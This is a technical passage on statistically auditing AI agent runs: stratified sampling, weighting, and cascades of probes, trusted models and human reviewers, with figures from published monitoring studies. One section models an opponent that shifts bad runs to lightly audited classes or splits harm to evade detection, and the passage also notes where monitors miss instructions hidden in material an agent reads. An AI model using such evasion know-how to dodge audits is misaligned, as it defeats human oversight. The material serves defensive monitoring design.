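The first section assumed one bad run in 100,000 in every class. Estimating the probability of an event that rare may take about a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which is every run the hypothetical operator completes in a week. This section therefore assumes much higher rates that rise with the danger of the work, from 0.01% in office and chat to 2% on training clusters and security tests. The four classes then contain 80, 150, 225 and 100 bad runs a week, or 555 in total.

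In stratified sampling, the team draws a separate random sample from each class, multiplies the share of bad runs it finds by the size of the class, and adds up the results. If it audits nᵢ of the Nᵢ runs in class *i*, the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) is about

Σᵢ Nᵢ² Sᵢ² / nᵢ, with Sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Sᵢ is the standard deviation within the class when a bad run counts as 1 and a harmless run as 0. It measures how much the runs in a class differ. If they were all harmless or all bad, Sᵢ would be 0 and a single audit would be enough to show which.

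The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the best way to divide a fixed number of audits in 1934. One more audit in class *i* lowers the variance by about Nᵢ²Sᵢ²/nᵢ². If this gain were larger in one class than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving an audit there. At the best allocation the gains are therefore equal, which means that NᵢSᵢ/nᵢ is the same in every class. With n audits in total,

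nᵢ = n · NᵢSᵢ / Σⱼ NⱼSⱼ.

Neyman allocation gives each class i audits in proportion to NᵢSᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of runs in the class and Sᵢ is the standard deviation of their outcomes, counting a bad run as 1 and any other run as 0. To estimate total harm instead of the number of bad runs, the operator counts each bad run as hᵢ, the harm from a bad run in that class, and allocates audits in proportion to NᵢhᵢSᵢ.

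| Traffic class | Assumed bad-run rate | Standard deviation | Audits for estimating the number of bad runs | Audits for estimating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and chat | 0.01% | 0.010 | 96 | 1 |
| Sandboxed coding | 0.1% | 0.032 | 57 | 9 |
| Production systems | 0.5% | 0.071 | 38 | 59 |
| Training clusters and security tests | 2% | 0.140 | 8 | 131 |

(The first split adds up to 199 because of rounding.)

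Weighting by harm almost reverses the ranking of classes by number of audits. The standard deviation on training clusters is 14 times that in office and chat, but training clusters have only 1/160 as many runs, so they get about an eleventh as many audits in the first split. A small error in the office rate matters in that split because the team multiplies it by 800,000. In the second split, each bad run on a training cluster counts 1,000 times as much as one in office and chat, so training clusters get about 88 times as many audits.

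For rare events, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the rate, so a class with 100 times the bad-run rate of another should get only ten times its coverage rate. Coverage should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the time an audit takes. If training-cluster runs took four times as long to read as other runs, the operator should halve their coverage rate relative to the rest.

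Compared with dividing the audits by class size alone, the first split halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of audits. But the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is still about 1,175 bad runs, when the true number is 555. In two weeks out of three, the team would find no bad runs, and the usual formula would then give a rate of zero with no uncertainty. With the second split, the team would find about three bad runs a week. The true harm is 124,000 units, and the standard error of its estimate is about 76,000 with the second split, compared with about 250,000 with the first.

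YouTube faces the same difficulty when it estimates how many of its videos break its rules. Liu (2019) explains in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 100 violating videos, but uniform samples often contain no examples of the rarer kinds of violation. The invented operator would need about 180,000 uniform audits to find 100 bad runs, which would take its team 17 years. YouTube instead applies a version of Neyman's rule to individual videos, making each video's chance of review proportional to the square root of the share of bad videos among those with the same classifier score.

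### Catching at least one bad run

For detection, the number of bad runs matters more than the rate. If a class contains m bad runs and the team audits each run with probability c, it misses all of them with probability (1 − c)ᵐ. Its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ᵐ.

Suppose five of the 5,000 runs on training clusters and security tests are bad. If the team spreads its 200 weekly audits evenly over all traffic, it audits 0.02% of these runs and has a 0.1% chance of catching at least one of the five. If it spends all 200 audits on these runs, it audits 4% of them and the chance rises to 18%. A 95% chance would take about 2,250 audits, or 11 weeks of the team's work.

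The formula is slightly off when the team draws exactly n different runs from a class of N, because each harmless run it reads makes the remaining ones more likely to be bad. The exact chance is

1 − [(N − n)/N] · [(N − n − 1)/(N − 1)] · … · [(N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)].

In the example, both formulas give 18%. With five audits in a class of ten runs, two of them bad, the exact chance is 78% and the approximation gives 75%.

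| Bad runs among the 5,000 | Chance of catching one with 200 audits | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4,750 |
| 5 | 18% | about 2,250 |
| 20 | 56% | about 700 |
| 100 | 98% | about 150 |

Random audits are therefore likely to miss a single disaster, but they are good at finding a problem that recurs. If five bad runs occurred every week, the team would have a 95% chance of catching at least one within 15 weeks.

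These figures assume that an auditor recognises every bad run. If the auditor's recall is s, the operator replaces c with cs. At the 90% recall assumed in the first section, the chance with 200 audits drops from 18% to 17%, and reaching a 95% chance requires about 2,500 audits.

Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation when they check a country's declared stocks. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency judges a sample by its chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. The inspectors start from an amount they must not miss, and this determines m. An AI operator could decide that it must not miss 5,000 units of harm. Five bad runs on training clusters would do that much harm, but it would take 500 in sandboxed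 coding, which are much easier to find.

When the audits find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n audits all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit with 95% confidence. After 200 clean audits on training clusters, the rate could still be 1.5%, or 75 bad runs a week. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 clean audits, which would take almost 29 years.

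### Sampling in proportion to size

Financial auditors often give larger items a higher chance of selection. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual euros at random and audit the payment or project each euro belongs to. A project worth €10 million is then ten times as likely to be selected as one worth €1 million.

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) works through an example with 3,852 EU-funded projects that spent €4.2 billion in total. The auditors want to know whether more than 2% of the spending was wrong, and calculate that they need a sample of 77.

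1. They divide the total spending by 77, which gives a cut-off of €54.6 million. They audit all eight projects above it.
2. They divide the remaining €3.41 billion by the remaining 69 audits, which gives an interval of about €49.5 million.
3. They put the other projects in random order, pick a random starting point within the first interval, and select the project that contains that euro. They then move forward one interval at a time and select a project at each step.
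4. They add the errors in the eight largest projects, €7.6 million, directly to the total. For each of the other 69, they calculate the share of its spending that was wrong and multiply it by the interval. This adds €54.2 million.

The estimated error is €61.8 million, or 1.47% of the spending, which is below the €84 million limit that the rules allow. However, the margin of error is €60.8 million, so the true error could be well above the limit. The auditors cannot reach a conclusion without further work.

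An AI operator could use expected harm in place of euros. The 1,000,000 weekly runs would do 11.8 million units of harm if every one of them were bad, so 200 audits give an interval of 59,000 units. The audits split into about 14, 25, 76 and 85, from the safest class to the most dangerous. No single run would do 59,000 units of harm, so none is certain to be audited. With 11,800 audits, the interval would fall to 1,000 units and the team would read every run on the training clusters.

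This split gives the same chance of detecting a given total harm, whichever class it occurs in. Five bad runs on training clusters and 500 in sandboxed coding both do 5,000 units of harm, and the team has about an 8% chance of catching at least one in either case. Neyman allocation doesn't equalize these chances, because it depends on how often the operator expects bad runs in each class.

The method fits accounts better than AI runs. A claim for €100 cannot overstate the spending by more than €100, but a chat that the operator values at one unit of harm may cause far more. Items with a recorded size of zero have no chance of selection, so if an AI operator assigned zero harm to a kind of work, the method would never select that work for audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which is in force, puts zero and negative amounts in a separate population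 and calculates no error rate for them. It also requires at least 30 items in a statistical sample and at least three in each group from which auditors draw at random. The harm split above, with its single audit of office and chat, would not meet the minimum of three.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

When coverage rates differ, the raw share of bad runs in the sample is misleading. If the team follows the harm split and finds three bad runs, all on training clusters, each stands for about 38 bad runs, because the team read one in 38 of the runs in that class. That gives an estimate of 115 bad runs a week. Applying the raw share, three out of 200 or 1.5%, to all runs would give 15,000.

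This correction is called inverse-probability weighting. Let qₖ be the probability that the team audits run k, and let yₖ be 1 if the run is bad and 0 if not. The estimated number of bad runs is the sum of yₖ/qₖ over the audited runs. Run k has probability qₖ of being audited and adds yₖ/qₖ to the sum if it is, so it contributes yₖ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the operator knows every coverage rate and none is zero. The European auditors apply the same correction when they multiply error shares by the interval.

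An unbiased estimate is right on average over many samples, but a single week's estimate can be far off. In the harm split, a bad run found on a production system counts as 763 bad runs, one in sandboxed coding as about 16,700, and one in office and chat as 800,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in tests of language models. When a sampling method covered the failures poorly, its weighted estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure turned up and dominated the result. Direct sampling didn't solve this, because with the same number of labels it found no failures in most of the tests.

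Pinterest has used weighted samples every day for more than a year to measure the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times a risk score, with a small constant added so that no item's chance is zero. A language model then labels the sample. At the same labelling budget, weighted sampling finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

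In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying views by the risk score made the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) 46% narrower. Using the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%. With the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. They recommend the mildest weighting that finds enough violations. When they made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the interval became up to 63% wider.

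An operator can also limit the damage from a poor score by first dividing the runs into groups, then favouring suspicious runs only within each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes this combination. Grouping guards against scores that do not match the true probabilities, and weighting concentrates the labels on the most informative cases.

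None of these corrections helps if some audits are missing for reasons related to their outcome. Liu warns that violations may take longer to confirm, so a violation rate based only on finished reviews would be too low. The same could happen to an operator that reports its bad-run rate every Friday, before its auditors have agreed on the worst cases.

Audits that the team chooses because something looks wrong have no known probability of selection, so the weighted estimate cannot include them. European auditors may add a sample of this kind when the random sample misses a high-risk area. The European Commission tells them to analyse the errors in the added sample separately and leave them out of the error rate.

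### Using human labels to correct a model's judgements

The operator also has 50,000 trusted-model checks a week, enough to read every run on the training clusters. Suppose the model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 5,000 runs with 100 bad ones, it flags 80 bad runs and 49 harmless ones, or 2.58% of the total. If the operator knows both error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate:

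(flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01) = 2%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. It is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when bad runs are rare. If that rate rose from 1% to 1.01% in office and chat, there would be 80 more false flags, and the corrected estimate would rise from 80 bad runs to about 180. In a similar example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of its flags are false. For that reason, Pinterest monitors false positives at least as closely as recall.

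The correction also assumes that the model makes errors equally often on every kind of run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027; released November 2026) tested this assumption for AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed its task. Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once, on a sample with human labels, and then use them to correct the results of every agent. But a judge may do worse on long runs, and some agents produce longer runs than others. In an earlier analysis, which the paper quotes but does not replicate, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third.

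The researchers compared the usual correction with random human audits in 250 runs of a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so it could fail only because those rates did not fit every agent.

| Method | Average error in the success rate (percentage points) | Share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
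| One correction for all agents | 16.8 | 1.6% |
| Judge plus uniform random audit | 2.3 | 93.9% |
| Judge plus audit aimed at uncertain cases | 2.1 | 95.0% |

The single correction never ranked the four agents correctly in any of the 250 trials.

A second simulation divided runs into 48 kinds by length, task and number of tool calls, and estimated the judge's error rates separately for each kind. With 600 human labels for estimating these rates, the average error was 18.8 percentage points, and with 4,800 it was still 7.7. When people instead labelled a random 12% of the runs under evaluation, the error was about 2 points.

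The audits in both simulations use a doubly robust estimator. The name means that the estimate is right if either the audit probabilities or the model's predictions are right. Let gₖ be the model's prediction for run k, and let Rₖ be 1 if a person audits the run and 0 if not. The estimated number of bad runs is

Σₖ [gₖ + (Rₖ/qₖ)(yₖ − gₖ)].

The first term adds up the model's predictions for all runs, and the second uses the audited runs to correct the model's mistakes. Suppose the model flags 129 of the 5,000 training-cluster runs, and people audit 200 of the 5,000 at random, so each audited run stands for 25. They find two false flags and one bad run the model missed. The corrected estimate is 129 − 50 + 25 = 104 bad runs, close to the true 100.

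Because the operator sets the audit probabilities itself, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is useless. If the model flagged nothing, the audits would still find four bad runs on average, giving an average estimate of 100. A good model makes the estimate more precise. In the example, the estimate from 200 audits alone has a standard error of about 48 bad runs. If the operator uses the model's flags to predict each run's probability of being bad, the standard error falls to 35. If it also uses Neyman allocation, which assigns 33 audits to flagged runs and 167 to unflagged runs, the standard error falls to 25.

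*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same estimator to calculate how many human reviews a study needs, and assigns more reviews to cases where the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly. Allocating audits unevenly does not always help much. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, uniform auditing produced an estimate with only about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation did.

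Adding more AI judges is a weaker remedy, because they may make the same mistakes. In another simulation, the researchers combined three judges without human labels. As the judges' errors became more alike, the average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while the error of an estimate that used a 10% human audit stayed below 1 point. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges, judges with highly correlated errors, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. Its confidence intervals remained valid each time, because their validity depends on the random audits and not on the judges' accuracy.

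Adding a model judge is not always worthwhile. Human labels can be used for direct audits or for measuring the judge's errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out which use is more efficient. The answer depends on how well the judge separates right from wrong, how many labels it takes to measure its errors, and what the model and the people cost.

The 12% audit rate is also far beyond the invented operator's capacity. It would require 120,000 audits a week across all traffic, or 600 on the training clusters alone. Ameur and colleagues estimated success rates, and successes are much more common than bad runs. With the same number of audits, the error relative to the true rate grows as the event becomes rarer. Their results support using random audits to correct a model, but do not show that 12% is enough to measure rare harm.

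### When bad runs move to other classes

All these allocations are based on the assumption that a bad run's class does not depend on the coverage rates. A strategic opponent chooses the class in response to those rates, and could also do the same harm through many small runs instead of one large one. The table shows the chance of catching at least one bad run when the opponent does 1,000 units of harm in a week.

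| How the opponent does 1,000 units of harm | Neyman allocation by harm | In proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run on training clusters | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 10 runs on production systems | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 100 runs in sandboxed coding | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 runs in office and chat | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Under Neyman allocation, an opponent who switches from training clusters to office work cuts the risk of detection by a factor of about 20. Sampling in proportion to size removes this advantage if the operator's harm figures are right, but it lowers the chance of catching an opponent who can only act through a single large run.

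The weighted estimate remains unbiased after such a move, because the operator still knows every run's chance of selection. But it will be misleading in most weeks. Suppose an opponent is responsible for 20 of the 100 bad runs on training clusters and replaces them with 2,000 bad coding runs that do the same total harm. The audits on training clusters now find fewer bad runs, and the nine coding audits find none in 88% of weeks, so the estimate usually falls even though the true harm has not changed. In the other weeks, each bad coding run found adds about 167,000 units to the estimate, more than all the harm that occurred.

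If the operator then uses the reported rates to set the next allocation, it may move even more audits away from the coding runs. In an extreme case that Liu describes, past samples contain no violations in some range of scores, so the estimated rate there is zero and the sampling rule never selects anything from that range again. Uploaders may also learn to make forbidden videos that the classifier scores as safe.

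To address this, Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample uniformly and targeting the rest. If the invented operator draws 40 of its 200 audits uniformly and divides the rest by harm, the classes receive about 33, 13, 49 and 105 audits. A single bad run can then count as at most 25,000 in the estimate, down from 800,000. The opponent's safest choice is now sandboxed coding, where 100 bad runs have a 0.9% chance of detection. That is seven times the lowest chance under pure Neyman allocation, but about half the chance under sampling in proportion to size.

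## Passing runs from cheap checks to trusted models to people

Random sampling gives every run in a class the same chance of being checked, although even a simple monitor can pick out the majority that look harmless. A cascade saves expensive checks by screening every run with a cheap monitor first. That monitor passes the runs it flags to a stronger monitor, which passes the ones it flags to people.

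The first stage is often a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. These are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The model produces them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. A small separate classifier that reads the text can do the same job. The second stage is the trusted-model check, and the third is the human audit.

### Cost, recall and precision

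Suppose a share p of N runs is bad. Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first monitor, and r₂ and f₂ those of the trusted model on the runs that reach it. The trusted model then reads

Q₂ = N [p r₁ + (1 − p) f₁]

runs, and people receive

Q₃ = N [p r₁ r₂ + (1 − p) f₁ f₂].

The overall recall, before any mistakes by the people, is r₁r₂. The precision, which is the share of runs reaching people that are bad, is N p r₁ r₂ / Q₃. If a check costs c₁, c₂ and c₃ at the three stages, the total cost is

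C = N c₁ + Q₂ c₂ + Q₃ c₃.

Suppose 100 of the invented operator's 1,000,000 weekly runs are bad. The first monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the runs it receives, the trusted model keeps 90% of the bad ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Runs read | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 1,000,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
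| Trusted model | 50,085 | 81 | 100 | 45% |

People receive 181 runs, 81 of them bad. This is within the operator's capacity of 200 audits, and the trusted model's workload almost exactly matches the 50,000 checks available. If the operator had used those checks on randomly chosen runs, the trusted model would have read five bad runs and flagged four or five of them.

Suppose a trusted-model check costs 1 unit, a first-stage check 0.001 and a human audit 500. The cascade then costs about 142,000 units, almost two-thirds of it for human audits. Having the trusted model read every run would cost 1,000,000 units before any human audits. It would also send people about 2,000 harmless runs along with 90 bad ones, and auditing 200 of these at random would reach only about nine of the bad ones. The first monitor is therefore useful even if trusted-model checks are free, because both monitors must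 wrongly flag a harmless run before it takes up a person's time. However, the first monitor misses ten bad runs, which later stages can't recover.

Precision depends heavily on how common bad runs are. With ten bad runs a week instead of 100, people would receive about 108 runs, and only eight would be bad.

The first monitor's false-positive rate has the largest effect on the trusted model's workload, since nearly all the runs the monitor passes on are harmless. If that rate doubles to 10%, the monitor flags about 100,000 runs, and the trusted model can read only half of them. If the trusted model picks runs at random, it reads 45 bad ones and flags about 40, so overall recall falls from 81% to 40%. The human reviewers' queue also shrinks, from 181 runs to about 140, so an operator that watches only that queue might think things have improved.

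Anthropic used a two-stage search to look for incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude, the company's own model, then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which took place in seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

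Before this search, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained the fourth. A cascade can catch only incidents in the runs that enter it, so a monitor with perfect recall would have missed it too.

### Ranking runs by likelihood ratio

When the trusted model cannot read every flagged run, it should not pick them at random. Most monitors give each run a score, and the operator can use test data to work out how much more common each score is among bad runs than among harmless ones. This is the likelihood ratio:

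Λ(x) = P(score x | bad) / P(score x | harmless).

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the runs with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest recall for any limit on the false-positive rate. The table splits the first monitor's results into four score bands, with rounded numbers.

| Score | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Likelihood ratio | Bad runs per 1,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
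| Very high | 60 | 5,000 | 120 | 12 |
| High | 20 | 15,000 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 10 | 30,000 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Low | 10 | 950,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last column shows why. If the trusted model skips 1,000 runs with very high scores and reads 1,000 with medium scores instead, it misses about 12 bad runs and finds 0.3 in their place. Reversing a swap like this can improve any selection that departs from the ranking, so no selection can beat the ranking.

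Ranking also reduces the damage when false positives double. If they double in each of the top three bands, the trusted model can still read every run with a very high or high score, and about a sixth of those with a medium score. It reads about 82 bad runs and flags 73 of them, compared with 40 when it picks at random. With only 20,000 checks in the original example, it would still read 80 of the 90 flagged bad runs.

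The likelihood ratios of two stages multiply if their errors are independent. A flag from the first monitor has a ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, and a flag from the trusted model has a ratio of 0.9/0.002, or 450. Together they multiply the odds that a run is bad by 8,100, from about 1:10,000 to 81:100. This matches the 81 bad and 100 harmless runs that reach people.

Where harm differs between traffic classes, the operator should rank runs by the probability that they are bad multiplied by the harm they would do. For rare events, this is close to pᵢ hᵢ Λ, where pᵢ is the class's rate of bad runs and hᵢ is the harm from one bad run. Suppose bad runs are equally common in all four classes and the scores work equally well in each. A training-cluster run with a low score then has a priority of about 105 (1,000 × 0.105), close to the 120 of an office chat with a very high score. A single score threshold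 for all traffic would send the chat to the trusted model but not the training-cluster run.

Pramod and colleagues take the idea of a fixed audit budget from AI control research, where a limited number of human audits go to the most suspicious outputs of a model the operator does not fully trust.

### Choosing runs where a second reading helps

The benefit of a second reading depends on how well the trusted model recognises the suspected problem, as well as on how suspicious the run is. Suppose two runs each have a 10% chance of being bad. One may involve data theft, which the model recognises 90% of the time, and the other may involve subtle code sabotage, which it recognises 30% of the time. Reading the first run has a 9% chance of catching a bad run, compared with 3% for the second. If the operator has audits to spare, it may be better to send the possible sabotage straight to a person.

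McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They send the conversations with scores closest to the median, where the probe is least certain, to a larger model and average the two scores. With the same amount of compute, the combination did better than either the probe or the larger model alone. This was true even when the second model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different kinds of mistakes.

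The median is a sensible boundary in these tests because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. It would be a poor one for the invented operator because, when only one run in 10,000 is bad, the runs around the median are ordinary harmless work and nearly all the bad runs score far above it.

Uncertainty also does not show whether the second model would do any better. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore train an extra probe to predict the benefit of asking it. For an input x whose correct label is y, they define the delegation value as

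v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

the probability that the stronger model gives to the correct label minus the probability that the first probe gives to it. A positive value means that the stronger model's score would improve on the probe's. The correct label is unknown in real use, so the extra probe learns to estimate v from the activations of past examples with known labels.

Two of the paper's examples show how the rules differ. In one, a doctor enters the findings of a wrist scan, which the test data label as low-stakes. The first probe classifies it correctly, but the stronger model gets it wrong with high confidence. The uncertainty rule would have sent the case to the stronger model and made the result worse, while the delegation-value probe kept the first probe's score. In the other, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The first probe classifies this as low-stakes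 with high confidence, so the uncertainty rule would not have sent it to the stronger model. The delegation-value probe did, and the stronger model corrected the mistake.

The system calls the stronger model whenever the predicted value is above a threshold. To set the threshold for these calls, Pona and colleagues test up to 100 candidates on labelled data that they did not use for training. They keep those that stay within the call budget with 90% confidence, and choose the one that performs best. The system can then decide about each input as it arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' method has to collect a batch first, which would be too slow for a blocking check.

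With a budget that allowed expert calls on 35% of inputs, the new method raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and AUC by 4.0 points over the uncertainty rule. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. When the second model was weaker than the probe, the method stopped calling it once further calls no longer helped, while rules with a fixed quota kept calling it.

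Both results come from data in which half of the cases were high-stakes, but almost none of the invented operator's runs are bad, and it can give only 5% of them a second reading. The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of a maximum budget, but that would mean little here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the operator's runs. Instead of accuracy, the operator would need a measure that gives much more weight to missed bad runs. The budget guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a new product or group of customers could break it.

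### How well current monitors perform

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the computing power of the language models they compare them with. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. Neither would be good enough to interrupt users directly. They argue that a first filter can accept many more false positives, because these only use some extra computing power, and that probes catch far more high-stakes conversations at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. For the invented operator, however, a rate of 20% would mean about 200,000 flags a week, four times what the trusted model can read. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, so operators should collect some labelled runs of their own.

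*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on this work. The paper's cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. A language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the prompts in between.

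Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash alone. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities would choose different thresholds.

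When harm is rare, it is risky to flag runs above an upper threshold using the probe's score alone. In the score bands above, only 60 of the 5,060 runs with very high scores are bad, so people would receive about 5,000 false alarms. For rare harm, it makes more sense to have the trusted model read the most suspicious runs too.

Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe can fail on inputs that differ from its training data. One common type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code. This type averages over the whole text, so a harmful request of a few lines has little effect on the score. The researchers' preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which cut misses on long prompts to 3%. Training on long prompts would also have worked but would have been 22 times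 as expensive.

Taking the highest score can instead cause more false positives on long texts, because they give a probe more chances to score something as suspicious. One version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Even the preferred probe flagged 1.2% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. A shift from short to long prompts could therefore raise an operator's false positive rate by up to about 70%, even with the same monitor.

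Anthropic's self-assessment method uses the full model as its own first-stage monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to judge the safety of the conversation. Claude's output covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the extra computing at less than 2%.

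At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure overlap with the classifier's flags, not recall across all harmful conversations. If the classifier missed a fifth of all harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch about 62% of the total, plus any it caught that the classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

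The table compares these first-stage results. The tests used different data and different definitions of harm, so it doesn't rank the systems.

| Monitor | Target | Share caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe of McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | 43% | 1% |
| Preferred probe of Kramár and colleagues | Short requests for cyberattacks | 91% | 0.7% on ordinary prompts, 7% on harmless security questions |
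| Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same tests | Short requests for cyberattacks | 91% | 0.3% on ordinary prompts, 14% on harmless security questions |
| Self-assessment of Zhang and colleagues | Conversations that a stronger classifier flags | 78% | 1% |

If the invented operator used a first stage that caught 78% of bad runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, the trusted model would receive only about 10,000 runs. It would send 70 bad runs and 20 harmless ones to people. Their queue would contain a much smaller share of harmless runs than in the original example, but 40,000 trusted-model checks would go unused and 11 more bad runs would get through. The operator should then lower the first threshold until the trusted model is checking as many runs as it can.

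According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system also groups each day's flags by customer organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. It once found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

Grouping flags by customer can make weak evidence much stronger. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer with 100 harmless conversations a day gets one false flag on average and has about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more. If 20 of the 100 conversations were harmful and the monitor caught 78% of them, the customer would get about 16 flags. The calculation assumes that false flags occur independently, but a security company whose employees ask about software flaws all day could collect dozens of false flags.

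The computation needed to monitor an agent also depends on how much the monitor reads at a time. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. One of the designs that needs the least computation reads only the agent's current message each time it acts. Another reads the whole conversation after every new message. In a run of 100 messages, half of them by the agent, the first design reads 50 messages in total, while the second reads 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050, unless it can reuse earlier computation. But the second can detect when a series of innocent-looking requests adds up to a harmful project, which may be impossible to tell from a single message. An operator could use the first design on everything and have the trusted model read the full history of the runs this flags, though the first stage would still miss some projects of this kind.

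In these tests, the monitors' accuracy depended heavily on what they were asked to judge. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests, and 0.99 on harmful instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the hidden instructions, which is close to guessing. On the split-up projects, all the monitors were poor at placing their first flag inside the harm window, neither too early nor too late.

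A high AUC does not guarantee a good first stage, because AUC averages performance over all thresholds and the operator can use only those that flag about 5% of runs. The benchmark's limit on false positives is almost twice that.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

Operators often measure each monitor's recall separately and multiply the results to estimate the recall of the whole sequence. This estimate is correct only if the stages make mistakes independently and the recall measured in tests also holds for the bad runs that matter.

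If one monitor wrongly flags a harmless run, the next is likely to flag it too. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. A first-stage monitor for cyberattacks would send many such questions to the second stage, where they would make up a much larger share of runs than in ordinary traffic. If the trusted model wrongly flagged 14% of the 50,000 harmless runs in its queue, people would receive about 7,000 false alarms. If they audited 200 flagged runs at random, they would review about two of the 81 bad runs. The operator should therefore measure the trusted model's false-positive rate on runs that the first stage has flagged.

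If both monitors miss exactly the same 10% of bad runs, the cascade catches 90%, compared with 81% if each misses 10% independently. But when the misses are shared, neither monitor can find the remaining 10%, even if the operator has the trusted model read some runs that the first stage did not flag.

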